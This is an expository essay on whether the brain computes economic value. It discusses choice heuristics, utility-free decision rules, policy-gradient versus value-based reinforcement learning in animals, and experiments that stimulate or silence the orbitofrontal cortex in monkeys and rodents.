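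Now suppose the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Both minimum gains are 0, so the chooser moves to the second step. The chances of winning nothing are 75 and 80 per cent, which are too close for the chooser to stop there. At the third step, the chooser takes the gamble on 4,000.

This pair of choices violates expected utility theory. Both probabilities in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first, which cuts both expected utilities to a quarter, so the better option should stay the same. But Kahneman and Tversky found that most people switch in the way the heuristic predicts. Brandstätter and colleagues show that the same three steps predict that people will take risks for unlikely gains, as buyers of lottery tickets do.

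The heuristic can even produce a circle of preferences, which no value function fits. Take three gambles that pay nothing if they lose:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $50 |
| B | 36% | $45 |
| C | 42% | $40 |

The probabilities of A and B differ by only 6 points, so the chooser takes A for its larger prize. She takes B over C for the same reason. But the probabilities of A and C differ by 12 points, so she takes C over A.

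Hayden and Niv also return to Bernoulli's coin game. A utility curve that flattens quickly enough to explain why people offer so little to play fails to predict their other choices. They cite work by Hayden and Platt in which a heuristic account matched people's choices in the game better.

These results make heuristics credible, but they don't show that people who violate expected utility theory are choosing without values. Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch between the 3,000 and 4,000 dollar gambles with prospect theory, in which people compute a value for each gamble but give distorted weights to the probabilities. Evidence about what people look at is also ambiguous. When people have to uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next. That fits the priority heuristic better than a model in which people value one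 option at a time. But in the attention-based models that Sripada defends, people also compare options attribute by attribute, adding each result to a running total of value.

### The same choices with and without values

In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) proved that a rule without utilities can reproduce the choices of a chooser who computes them exactly. For example, a chooser who computes the expected values of an 80 per cent chance of 10 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of 14 dollars gets 8 and 7 dollars, and takes the first gamble.

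A chooser using this rule divides the difference between the gambles on each attribute by the average for that attribute. The probabilities differ by 0.3 and average 0.65, which gives a relative difference of 0.46. The prizes differ by 4 and average 12, which gives 0.33. The relative difference is larger for probability, so the chooser decides on probability alone and takes the first gamble.

The agreement is not a coincidence. Write the probabilities as P + p and P − p, and the prizes as R + r and R − r, so that P and R are averages. The first gamble has the higher expected value when

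(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

p/P > −r/R

If one gamble has the better probability and the other the better prize, the gamble with the higher expected value is the one that is ahead on the attribute with the larger relative difference. Choice data therefore cannot show whether someone calculated expected values or only compared attributes. Piantadosi and Hayden extended the argument to curved utilities, delayed rewards and options with many attributes, provided that there are only two options and that utility can be written as a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. They doubt that people generally use the rule, but they wanted to show that a plausible mechanism without utilities could exist.

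They also simulated what the rule would look like in a recording. The difference on the selected attribute, which the rule uses to choose, had a correlation of 0.83 with the difference in expected value and 0.45 with the first gamble's probability of winning. An experimenter who averaged over trials could easily mistake the first correlation for a comparison of values. This is a problem mainly for reports of value differences, and a weaker challenge to the juice experiments, in which the value of a single offer described the neurons' activity better than the difference did.

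Padoa-Schioppa (2015) objected in a commentary on the paper that the rule fails for goods of different kinds. A chooser can calculate the relative difference between two probabilities, but not between apple flavour and orange flavour, because neither flavour is larger than the other. He noted that much of the evidence for value neurons comes from choices between goods of different kinds.

In their *Response* (2015), Piantadosi and Hayden answered that the chooser could look up a number for each flavour in a stored table. For a monkey that trades 1 drop of grape juice for 3 of apple, the table would contain 3 for grape and 1 for apple. If offered 2 drops of grape or 5 of apple, the monkey would compare the relative difference in flavour, which is 1, with that in amount, which is 0.86. Since the difference in flavour is larger, it would go by flavour and take the grape, without computing that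 the offers are worth 6 and 5.

The answer works as algebra, but the numbers in the table are what a drop of each juice is worth to that monkey, expressed on one scale. The monkey avoids a multiplication but still uses a common currency. The same difficulty arises when options have several attributes. The method adds up the differences in, say, price, comfort and distance to see which option comes out ahead, and that sum requires an exchange rate between price and comfort. Sripada's definition of a common currency includes a shared scale for the differences between options, so he would count this chooser as having one. Hayden and Niv would not, since neither option has a value of its own. Piantadosi and Hayden's proof shows only that choices cannot reveal whether the brain values each option separately, not that the brain can do without a common scale.

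### Ranks in memory and a swarm of bees

In *Decision by sampling*, Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) proposed that people have no internal scale for money, time or probability. A person judges a sum of money by comparing it with a sample of sums she remembers, noting only which is larger. The sum's subjective value is its rank in that sample.

Suppose the sums that come to mind are 5, 8, 10, 15, 25, 30, 50, 100, 200 and 500 dollars. Then 20 dollars ranks above four of them, 120 dollars above eight and 220 dollars above nine. The first extra 100 dollars raises the rank by four places, and the next raises it by one. The diminishing worth of money that Bernoulli described appears without any utility curve, because she has met more small sums than large ones.

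The rank of 120 dollars would change if other sums came to mind, so it is not the fixed worth that economic value requires. But a person choosing between two jobs still has to combine salary with commuting time. *Process Tracing, Sampling, and Drift Rate Construction* (Stewart and Mullett, 2019) describes choice as the result of many simple comparisons between attribute values. If every favourable comparison adds one point to a job's total, salary and commuting time count towards the same total, which is a kind of common scale, though it need not last beyond the choice.

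Hayden and Niv also describe how a swarm of honeybees picks a nest site. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. A scout typically checks three or four of these, and estimates even those badly. If the site seems good enough, she returns and signals its quality to other bees. The sites then compete for supporters, and the more supporters a site has, the more it attracts. This positive feedback largely determines which site the swarm chooses. Some theories of the brain describe decisions similarly, as a race between groups of neurons towards a threshold.

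An observer who counted each site's supporters would find that the count correlates with the site's value, although no bee had calculated that value. Neural recordings could mislead in the same way. The swarm's choice still depends on value, because each scout roughly estimates a site's quality and the swarm needs those estimates to start the feedback in the right direction. Bees show that a group can choose well with poor valuations and no central comparison.

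### Preferences that depend on the question

If the brain used one value function, different ways of asking about the same options should give the same ranking. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that they often don't. When people choose between gambles like a 90 per cent chance of winning 10 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of winning 90 dollars, many prefer the safer one but ask for more money to sell the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than looking up existing ones.

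Valuations of unlike things can be just as unstable. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, cite a study in which the amount people paid to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. They argue that people compare options only with respect to a particular purpose, which they call a covering value. A university choosing between a stronger researcher and a stronger teacher can rank them as researchers or as teachers, but in Walasek and Brown's view there is no further scale of academic quality on which better research could outweigh worse teaching. If so, preference reversals are unsurprising, because changing the question can change the purpose.

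Some of the disagreement between measures is probably noise. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that when people chose between the same gambles once on a computer and once on paper, their choices correlated at an average of only 0.26. That figure is approximate because it rests on only some of the problems, but noise on this scale would make any two measures of preference look inconsistent. Noise would not explain why preference reversals tend to go in one direction.

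A brain that values options could still produce that pattern if its values depend on attention. Asking for a price may draw attention to the amounts of money, which favours the 90 dollar prize, while a choice may draw attention to the chance of winning. Each answer would then come from a value computed with attention on a different feature, much as attention to sweetness or crunch changes the value of the orange and the apple. The good-based model also says that the brain computes values at the time of choice, so value computation is compatible with the claim that people construct preferences on the spot. Lichtenstein and Slovic's findings do count against the idea that the brain stores a fixed value and consults it however someone asks the question.

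Hayden and Niv warn that this reply could let a theorist explain any choice by adjusting the options' values to fit. An apple could have one value after a person has eaten an orange, another after she has chosen one and a third after she has only seen one. Saying that she chose the apple for its value would then add nothing to a description of what she did and what happened just before.

This objection is fair against anyone who adjusts values after the fact, but it has less force against a model that specifies in advance what can change them. The attention-based models allow only shifts of attention, comparisons between options and random noise to change values. That is enough to predict the effect of adding a near-copy of the orange. Experiments on similar choices could have contradicted this prediction, but they found the effect. However, the values in such a model depend on the other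 options present, so a defender who relies on it gives up the menu-invariant values of the good-based model, at least for those choices.

### The relativity problem

Hayden and Niv imagine the best possible evidence for a value neuron. The neuron's firing matches an animal's values as precisely as choices can reveal them, and any procedure that changes those values changes the firing as predicted. Even then, the neuron might encode preference rather than value. To find out, we would need a case in which value and preference differ, and then check which one the firing matches. But researchers infer value from preference, so they never observe such a case. If we assume that the two can differ, it is no longer clear what defines value. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, after Einstein, because there is no outside reference frame for calibrating value.

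Hayden and Niv support the argument with experiments by Tom Schonberg and colleagues on cued approach. In a typical version, people see pictures of snacks one at a time and quickly press a button when they hear a tone, which plays only with certain snacks. They get no reward for pressing. Later, when they choose between snacks they initially valued about equally, they tend to pick the ones that came with the tone. The snacks have not changed, so Hayden and Niv conclude that preference can change without a change in economic worth.

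If the relativity problem is as serious as Hayden and Niv claim, the cued-approach experiments cannot show that preference changed while value stayed the same. Economic value is subjective, so the training may have made the unchanged snack worth more to participants. To rule this out, Hayden and Niv would have to measure value separately from preference, which they say nobody can do.

Memory research also faces this problem, because psychologists cannot observe the strength of a memory directly. They infer it from what people recall, how quickly they recall it and how confident they are, and they trust the inference when these measures agree and predict something new. Inferences about value could be trusted on the same grounds, and the dopamine recordings by Stauffer and colleagues already give them some independent support. A positive result in the additivity test that Hayden and Niv propose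 would add to that support, even though they call the relativity problem "insurmountable".

So the disagreement between measures matters more to their case than the relativity problem. If choices, prices and ratings rank the same options differently, there is no single quantity for a neuron to match, but if they agree, value is no more problematic than memory strength. The relativity problem does rule out a common inference. Researchers cannot fit a value function to a monkey's choices, find neurons that correlate with it and conclude that the monkey chose by comparing values, because that assumes what is in dispute.

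## How a policy is learned directly, and whether the learning needs value

Hayden and Niv propose an alternative to valuation, in which the brain learns a policy directly from reward. *Policy learning* (Braun, 2020), a lecture that draws on Dayan and Abbott's neuroscience textbook, contrasts the two approaches using bees looking for nectar. An indirect actor estimates the reward to expect from each kind of flower and acts on those estimates, while a direct actor adjusts its actions in response to rewards without estimating them first.

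Hayden and Niv's example has four actions that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. We can picture each action as a monkey pulling one of four levers.

### Changing tendencies with each reward

Suppose the monkey has a tendency H(a) to press each lever a. A softmax turns the four tendencies into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(H(a)) / Σ exp(H(b)), summing over all four levers b

This resembles softmax choice between action values, but a tendency does not estimate anything and has no unit such as drops of juice. Only the differences between tendencies matter, so adding 1,000 to every tendency leaves the probabilities unchanged (McGill University lecture slides, 2023).

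After each press, all four tendencies change. The coding notebook *Gradient Bandit* gives the rule, which in slightly different notation is

H(a) ← H(a) + α (R − B) (c(a) − π(a))

Here α is the learning rate and R is the reward the monkey has just received. B is a baseline, usually the average reward so far. The term c(a) is 1 for the lever the monkey pressed and 0 for the others.

For example, a monkey might start with all four tendencies at 0, so that it presses each lever with a probability of 0.25. The baseline B is 2.25, the average of the four payoffs, and α is 0.4. The monkey happens to press the third lever and gets 3 drops, which is 0.75 more than the baseline. The third tendency rises by 0.4 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.225, and each of the others falls by 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075. The probability of pressing the third lever rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, and the probability for each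 of the other three drops to about 0.23. The fourth lever has become less likely even though it pays as much as the third.

Rules of this kind are called policy-gradient methods because, on average, they move the policy in the direction that increases reward fastest. If q(a) is the payoff of lever a, the average reward under the policy is J = Σ π(a) q(a). The slope of J with respect to the tendency for lever a is π(a) (q(a) − J). For the monkey's starting policy, the four slopes are −0.31, −0.06, 0.19 and 0.19. The changes average out to these slopes over many presses, though a single press is not enough to determine them.

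The baseline does not change that average. Slides from the University of Edinburgh show that subtracting it from every payoff leaves the slope the same, because the probabilities always sum to 1. But the baseline does make learning less erratic. With B at 0, pressing the worst lever would raise that lever's tendency by 0.3, because 1 drop is more than 0. The monkey would still learn, but only because the better levers gain more when it presses them. With B at 2.25, the same press lowers the tendency by 0.375.

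If the monkey could follow the exact slope, the probabilities of pressing the third and fourth levers would rise together to 0.5 each. But it learns from individual presses, and the first press has already made the third lever more likely than the fourth. This gap tends to grow, because the average change in a lever's tendency is proportional to the probability of pressing it. On the next trial, the third lever's tendency rises by 0.086 on average and the fourth's by 0.063.

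This effect fades once the monkey has almost stopped using the first two levers. Its average reward is then close to 3 drops, so neither good lever gives more than the baseline. If the rewards never varied and the baseline were exact, the split between the third and fourth levers would stay where it was. But if the drops vary a little in size, chance keeps shifting the split. The shifts are smallest when one lever has nearly all the probability, so the monkey will usually end up with a strong preference for one of the two.

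Hayden and Niv give 0, 0, 1, 0 as a possible set of final weights, and 0, 0, 0, 1 would be just as good. Partway through learning, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. The fourth lever's weight is then much closer to the second's than to the third's, even though the fourth lever pays more than the second and the same as the third. An observer could not recover the payoffs of 1 and 2 drops from the final weights or from the final choices alone.

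### Where each algorithm stores a value

Q-learning is the standard method for learning action values. In tasks with several steps, Jensen gives its update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. With the four levers there is no next state, so the middle term disappears. If every value starts at 2.25 and α is 0.4, one press of the third lever raises its value to 2.55 and leaves the others alone. After enough presses of every lever, the values settle at 1, 2, 3 and 3. With softmax choice and β = 2.5, the monkey would then press the third and fourth levers 48 per cent of the time each, so the tie survives.

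A Q-learner needs to explore. Suppose all its values start at 0 and it always takes the action with the highest value. If it presses the first lever and gets 1 drop, that lever's value rises to 0.4, and the learner never tries another. Jensen describes the usual remedies, which are softmax choice or a small fixed chance of acting at random. Even then, the stored value of a rarely tried action may be badly wrong.

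In actor-critic learning, the critic has one value, V, for facing the four levers. *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* stresses that this value is the same whichever action the animal takes. If V is 2.25 and the third lever pays 3 drops, the prediction error δ is 3 − 2.25 = 0.75. The actor uses δ where the earlier rule used R − B, so its tendencies change by the same amounts as in the first example. The critic also uses δ to update V, which rises to 2.325 if the critic's learning rate is 0.1. At the end of learning, V is 3.

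| Learner | Values it stores | After learning | What it consults to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | one for each action | 1, 2, 3, 3 | the action values |
| Actor-critic | one for the whole situation | 3 | tendencies, near 0, 0, 1, 0 as probabilities |
| Policy gradient | none, apart from the baseline | baseline near 3 | tendencies, near 0, 0, 1, 0 as probabilities |

Policy-gradient learning partly relies on value when it uses a baseline. In a task with only one situation, the baseline is the average reward so far, which estimates that situation's value, as the critic does. A policy-gradient learner can work without a baseline, but it will usually learn less steadily.

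The critic's value also depends on which brain regions control behaviour. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* notes that V assumes the animal will keep acting as it did during learning, which is a problem if the striatum shares control with other regions. Suppose the striatal actor has learned to choose the third lever, but another region makes the monkey press the first lever half the time. The critic's V will settle at 2, although the actor would earn 3 if it alone controlled the choice. Q-learning avoids this problem because the value of pressing the third lever is 3 regardless of which region caused the press.

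A Q-learner and a policy learner also react differently when rewards change. If the third lever stops giving reward, one unrewarded press lowers the Q-learner's value for it from 3 to 1.8, well below the fourth lever's value of 3. For a policy learner that presses the third lever with probability 0.97, the same press produces a prediction error of −3, but the lever's tendency falls by only 0.4 × 3 × 0.03 = 0.036, so its probability hardly changes. The policy learner also has no record that the fourth lever was just as good.

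### The argument from simplicity

In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) proposed policy-gradient learning as a minimal model of operant behaviour, behaviour that changes because of its consequences. They argued that policy-gradient models are simpler than value-based ones because they improve behaviour without first learning action values, and that they explain several behavioural and neural findings more simply.

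The argument appeals to parsimony. The experimenter sees the lights, the levers and the presses, but a value-based model adds hidden quantities between what the animal sees and what it does, and a rule for turning those quantities into choices. That rule usually has its own parameter, such as the softmax temperature, which the experimenter has to estimate. If a policy model fits the same presses without the hidden quantities, we have less reason to believe in them. It may also be easier for an animal to learn which of two actions is better than to learn how much better it is.

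A policy-learning model may have advantages besides fewer parameters. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* reports that such a model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of parameters.

### When the reward comes later

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, accept much of the criticism of value but deny that policy-gradient learning avoids it. A policy-gradient learner does not consult values when it acts. In their view, it still needs them in order to learn. They point to the policy-gradient theorem, which gives the slope of expected total reward for tasks of any length:

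slope of J = E[Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s)]

E is the average over the states and actions that the policy produces. The last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, and for a softmax policy it is the factor c(a) − π(a) from the lever example. The term in front of it is the action value, Q, so an action with a higher Q gets a larger push.

This is hard to see with the four levers, because each press ends the trial, so the action value is just the expected reward. The same is true of many laboratory tasks. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, for example, models a learner that makes a single decision about a stimulus, so the update can use the reward directly. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of such tasks has led people to think that immediate reward drives policy learning in general.

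A two-step task separates reward from value. A rat comes to a junction. If it turns left, it gets 1 drop of juice and the trial ends. If it turns right, it gets nothing yet but enters a chamber with two levers, one of which gives 3 drops and the other nothing.

First suppose that the rat updates its turning tendencies using only the immediate reward. It starts by turning each way half the time, so its average immediate reward at the junction is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, each right turn changes the tendency to turn right by 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.1. The 3 drops that the rat gets a moment later don't affect this update. The rat therefore learns to turn left, and gets 1 drop per trial instead of 3.

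REINFORCE, the best-known policy-gradient method, instead uses the return, the total reward from the choice onwards. If the rat presses each lever half the time, right turns have an average return of 1.5 and left turns 1, so the average at the junction is 1.25. When the rat turns right and finds the good lever, its return is 3, which is 1.75 above the average, and the tendency to turn right rises by 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.35. As the rat gets better at choosing the lever, the value of turning right rises towards 3.

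The values here depend on the rat's current behaviour. For a rat that starts out pressing the good lever only one time in five, turning right has a value of 0.6. Its updates will favour the left turn until its behaviour in the chamber improves.

Actor-critic learning and Q-learning solve the problem another way, by letting the chamber itself acquire value. If the chamber's value starts at 0, one reward of 3 drops raises it to 1.2 with the same learning rate. The next time the rat turns right, entering the chamber produces a positive prediction error, which strengthens the turn before any juice arrives. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes the same process for longer chains, under the older name "conditioned reinforcement". In a chain with a reward only at the end, a learner that relies only on immediate reward cannot tell correct early actions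 from wrong ones. Once the last state before the reward becomes rewarding itself, the state before it can become rewarding too, and so on back to the start.

Fox and Loewenstein conclude that a policy-gradient learner must still represent action values, but that these values are "volatile". The learner computes them from one episode, uses them to adjust the policy and then discards them. A value-based learner instead keeps the values and derives a policy from them each time it acts. Both kinds of learner alternate between evaluating the current policy and improving it.

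The theorem supports a slightly weaker conclusion than this. When the rat presses the two levers equally often, Q for turning right is 1.5, but the return on any one trial is either 3 or 0. The returns average 1.5 over many trials, which is enough for the updates to push the policy in the right direction. The rat's brain never needs to represent the number 1.5. Action values therefore determine the average course of policy learning, but the learner may use only single samples of them. A neuroscientist looking for neurons that encode Q in such an animal could fail to find any.

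### Eligibility traces and the cost of memory

In a footnote, Fox and Loewenstein mention policy-gradient methods that do not represent value directly, even during learning. These methods use eligibility traces. Slides from EPFL describe a trace as a candidate change to the connection between two neurons. Activity in both neurons sets the trace, which then decays. The change becomes lasting only if a dopamine signal arrives before the trace fades.

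At the junction, a right turn would leave a trace of 0.5 on the tendency to turn right, which is the factor c(a) − π(a) from before. If the trace fades by a tenth, to 0.45, before the juice arrives, the 3 drops raise the tendency by 0.4 × 3 × 0.45 = 0.54, ignoring the baseline. A REINFORCE learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would compute a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and raise the tendency by 0.4 × 2.7 × 0.5, which is also 0.54. The two learners make the same change, but the one with traces never adds up a return, because each reward acts on whatever traces are left when it arrives.

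A trace that decays slowly gives a nearly unbiased but noisy estimate of the slope, while one that decays quickly gives a steadier but more biased estimate, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If only a fifth of the trace survived until the juice arrived, 3 drops would count as 0.6 at the junction. That is less than the 1 drop for turning left, so the rat would learn the wrong turn.

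Fox and Loewenstein reply that a mathematical transformation can still extract the value from such a system. They leave these methods aside because researchers who model behaviour seldom use them. But an observer's ability to calculate a value from the traces and rewards does not show that the brain does so, just as an observer's ability to describe billiards shots with geometry does not show that the players calculate it. The case in the footnote matters most for the question of whether animals represent value, because it is a policy learner that takes later rewards into account without forming a value for any action or state.

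The footnote also affects Fox and Loewenstein's reply to Bennett and colleagues on simplicity, which is that parameter count is only one measure of a model's complexity. A REINFORCE learner has to remember every state and action until the episode ends, because the returns aren't available before then. The rat has to remember only one turn and one lever press, but an animal foraging for a day might have to remember thousands of actions. A Q-learner can update after every step and forget what came before, so the policy model needs more memory even though it has fewer parameters.

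This criticism of REINFORCE as a model of an animal is fair. It is weaker against learning with traces, which needs one fading quantity for each tendency, however long the episode lasts. Actor-critic learning can also update after every step, but it does so by storing the values of states.

Value-based methods save memory by making stronger assumptions. Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future and that the goal is a discounted sum of separate rewards. Both assumptions may fail for animals. Suppose a bird needs at least 3 berries by nightfall to survive and gains nothing from a fourth. The worth of the next berry depends on how many the bird has already eaten, so no fixed reward per berry describes its goal. A policy-gradient method can still learn in this case if it receives a score for the whole day. Fox and Loewenstein therefore want researchers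 to examine what animals are trying to achieve before arguing about which algorithm the animals use. They argue that value appears in every method in the standard framework because the framework defines the goal in terms of value.

### Juice against warmth

A policy learner can therefore do without action values when it acts, and possibly when it learns, but it is harder to see how it could do without R. Suppose a monkey is thirsty and cold, and one lever gives it juice while the other gives a minute of warm air. After each press, the update needs a single number for R. If juice counts as 2 and warm air as 3, the baseline settles between them, juice falls below it, and the monkey ends up pressing for warmth. If we swap the numbers, it ends up pressing for juice. Something has to set how much juice counts relative to warmth during learning, even if the monkey never uses that comparison afterward.

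Sripada makes this his main reply to the claim that policy learning does not involve value. He treats the total reward in an episode as the common currency of the learning phase, which lets the learner compare episodes that brought food with episodes that brought safety.

Sripada's second argument is weaker. He argues that a policy learner that has found the best policy has learned something about value, namely that these actions maximise it. His example is rock, paper, scissors, in which the best policy is to play each move a third of the time. But that policy is the same whether the reward for winning is 1 drop of juice or 100, so it doesn't represent magnitudes, as his own definition of a common currency requires.

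The brain could avoid needing an exchange rate by learning a separate policy for each need, with juice training one and warmth training the other. Each policy would need only a scale for its own kind of reward. The problem returns when the monkey is both thirsty and cold, because something has to decide which policy to follow. Sripada discusses a similar conflict, in which one system in the brain assigns a value of 12 to option A and 4 to option B, while another has learned a policy that selects B. These outputs can't be compared. He suggests that the brain instead learns how much it gains by following each system, which gives it a common currency for comparing the systems, though not the options.

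As evidence, he cites work by Kool, Gershman and Cushman on when people plan ahead instead of relying on habit. People planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. A rule of planning whenever stakes are high would not produce this pattern. However, the choice in these experiments was between two ways of pursuing the same reward, so the results do not show how an animal settles a conflict between thirst and cold.

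Hayden and Niv suggest another way out, which is that some learning algorithms can work with evaluations that are only relative to the current options and don't apply in other situations. The update in the lever example doesn't fit this description as it stands, because R − B subtracts one amount from another, and both have to be on the same scale.

A learner that used only comparisons would meet it. Suppose that on each trial the monkey sees what both levers would have given it. It strengthens its tendency to choose the lever whose outcome it prefers at that moment, always by a fixed amount, and weakens its tendency to choose the other. It needs to know that it prefers the warm air to the juice, but not by how much. Such a learner has no cardinal scale, and its preferences could even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

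It would make some poor choices as a result. If one lever always gives 1 drop, and another gives 10 drops on four trials out of ten and otherwise nothing, the first lever wins six comparisons out of ten. The monkey would come to prefer it, although the second gives four times as much on average. A learner that used the size of each win would avoid this mistake, but it would then have a shared scale for differences, which is enough for a common currency by Sripada's definition. Delayed rewards add another difficulty. A rat that has turned right at the junction doesn't find out on that trial what turning left would have brought, so it would have to remember or imagine that outcome to compare the two.

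## What happens to choice when the orbitofrontal cortex is disturbed

If a monkey chooses differently when researchers switch off the OFC or pass a current through it, activity there contributes to the choice. Recordings alone can't show this, because neurons whose firing varies with value may only be tracking arousal or licking.

A change in choice after the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is disturbed does not show what its neurons encode. Covering a monkey's eyes would ruin its choices between juices shown on a screen, although the eyes don't encode value. If the OFC stored a policy, disturbing it would make choices erratic too. The most informative experiments therefore test for a particular change that disturbing value neurons would produce and disturbing most other neurons would not. A lack of change is also hard to interpret, since another region may have taken over, or the method may have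 silenced too few neurons.

### Stimulating the OFC in monkeys

Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested such a prediction in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020). Monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other and then chose between them. In some sessions the researchers passed a current of 25, 50 or 125 microamperes (µA) through the OFC during the first offer, and in others during the second.

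The prediction follows from range adaptation. Suppose grape offers run from 0 to 4 drops on a given day, apple offers run from 0 to 6, and the monkey trades 1 drop of grape for 3 of apple. The grape offers are then worth between 0 and 12 drops of apple. If the firing rates of both groups of offer value cells span 10 spikes per second over these ranges, one extra spike per second is worth 1.2 drops of apple in the grape cells but only 0.6 in the apple cells. If the current adds one spike per second to both groups, an even choice between 1 drop of grape and 3 of apple becomes 4.2 against 3.6, and the monkey should take the grape.

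The monkeys' choices did shift towards the juice with the larger range. The shift was greatest at 50 µA and disappeared at 100 µA and above. Currents that strong can set off spikes that travel backwards along nerve fibres and cancel natural ones. As the current increased, the monkeys also became more likely to reject whichever offer was on the screen during stimulation.

Distraction or confusion would not favour the juice with the larger range, so the result is good evidence that the OFC supplies a graded signal about each offer and that the monkey uses it to choose. It also partly answers Hayden and Niv's relativity problem, because the researchers predicted a change in choice from how the neurons fire.

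However, the experiment doesn't show that the signals share a common currency. A cell could track only the number of drops of grape juice, as a fraction of the day's largest offer. When the monkey sees 2 drops out of a possible 4, this cell would fire at the middle of its range. An adapting offer value cell would do the same, because the offer is worth 6 out of a possible 12. Stimulating either kind of cell would have the same effect, and the brain could apply the exchange rate between grape and apple later, when it compares the offers.

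At 125 µA, stimulation also made the monkeys' choices noisier when delivered during the second offer, but not the first. A monkey can value each offer as it appears but can compare them only once it has seen both, so the timing suggested that the current had disrupted the comparison. But a current that strong can also affect nerve fibres passing near the electrode, so the comparison might have been happening elsewhere.

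Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa therefore used only 5 to 15 µA in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. Two monkeys completed 91 sessions of about 400 trials each. Stimulation again made choices noisier during the second offer but not during the first. The exchange rate between the juices stayed the same. The monkeys made no more errors than usual, responded just as quickly and were no more likely to repeat their last choice, so they had not simply lost interest. The researchers concluded that the current had disturbed the comparison of values but not the values themselves.

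They also took the timing as evidence against models in which a chooser accepts or rejects one option at a time, an idea Hayden has developed with Moreno-Bote. Noise during either offer should disrupt such a process. They did not rule out that other regions, including motor areas, contribute to the comparison.

The timing has other possible explanations. While the monkey looks at the second offer, it must also remember the first, so the current might have disturbed its memory. The monkey may also have been comparing flavour with flavour and amount with amount, as in Piantadosi and Hayden's rule, rather than comparing values. It would still have had to wait for the second offer.

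It is also strange that choices became noisier at 5 to 15 µA and at 125 µA, but not at 25 or 50 µA. The researchers speculate that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, upsetting a balance between excitation and inhibition that the comparison depends on, while medium currents may excite both kinds of neuron and preserve the balance. This explanation has not been tested directly, so the case for a separate comparison stage is weaker than the case that the OFC supplies a signal about each offer.

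Stimulating the OFC cannot show that it is necessary for choice, because false signals from a region can distort choices even if the brain could choose without that region. Testing necessity requires silencing the OFC. WashU Medicine announced that the 2020 results showed values computed in the OFC to be "a necessary part of making a choice", but those results came from stimulation.

### Silencing the OFC in mice and rats

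In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Masaru Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the lateral orbital area, which they regard as the mouse equivalent of the monkey OFC. Their mice chose between water and sugar water by licking one of two spouts. An odour on each side indicated which liquid that spout offered, and the strength of the odour indicated how much. In seven of the mice, inhibitory neurons carried a protein that made them fire in blue light, and their firing silenced the neurons around them.

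With the light on, all seven mice chose more erratically. The exchange rate between the liquids rose in some sessions and fell in others, with no obvious pattern. Most of the mice also relied more on simpler habits, such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice, though in some sessions they alternated instead. The light had no such effect on three control mice without the protein. In the five mice that received the protein by injection, the disruption was greater when the injection had reached more of the lateral orbital area, and no neighbouring area showed that relationship.

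Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found a similar disruption in rats choosing between blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water. When they silenced the ventrolateral OFC in 12 rats, the rats took the larger reward less often and hesitated longer over easy choices. Each rat normally mildly preferred one flavour, but its preference on silenced trials was unrelated to that usual preference.

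Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, part of the region that modellers often treat as the actor, also made rats take the larger reward less often but didn't change their flavour preferences. Silencing only the fibres that run from the OFC to the dorsomedial striatum had the same effect. Recordings showed which side a rat was about to choose slightly earlier in the OFC than in the dorsomedial striatum, but only on trials when the rat took the larger reward. The OFC therefore seems to send the striatum information that it uses to pick a side.

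Gore and colleagues also gave the rats a version of the task without a choice. The rats responded faster to cues for larger rewards, even with the OFC silenced, so they could still see the cues and remember how much water each one signalled. Some other part of the brain must be able to track the expected amount. But this control provides little evidence about subjective worth, because it tested responses to different amounts, while silencing the OFC had disrupted the preference between flavours.

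Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory obtained very different results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) trained six rats to choose between food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. Symbols on two touchscreens showed a rat which pellets it could have and how many. When the researchers silenced the medial OFC, the rats' choices hardly changed. On average, a rat was indifferent between one preferred pellet and about 1.65 of the other kind, with the medial OFC active or silenced. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth in this ratio. Silencing the medial OFC did not make choices noisier either.

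The method had clearly affected the rats' brains, because it impaired the same animals in a progressive-ratio task, in which they have to work harder for each successive reward. In the laboratory's earlier experiment with the same choice task, silencing the lateral OFC had no effect on choice either.

Kuwabara and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiment had not silenced enough of the lateral OFC. The protein used in those rats is often less effective than the method Kuwabara's team used, and it takes time to build up. The rats did the choice task before the task that showed that the silencing worked, in which a food loses its value and normal animals respond less to its cue. The lateral OFC might therefore have been more active during the choice task than the earlier researchers realised.

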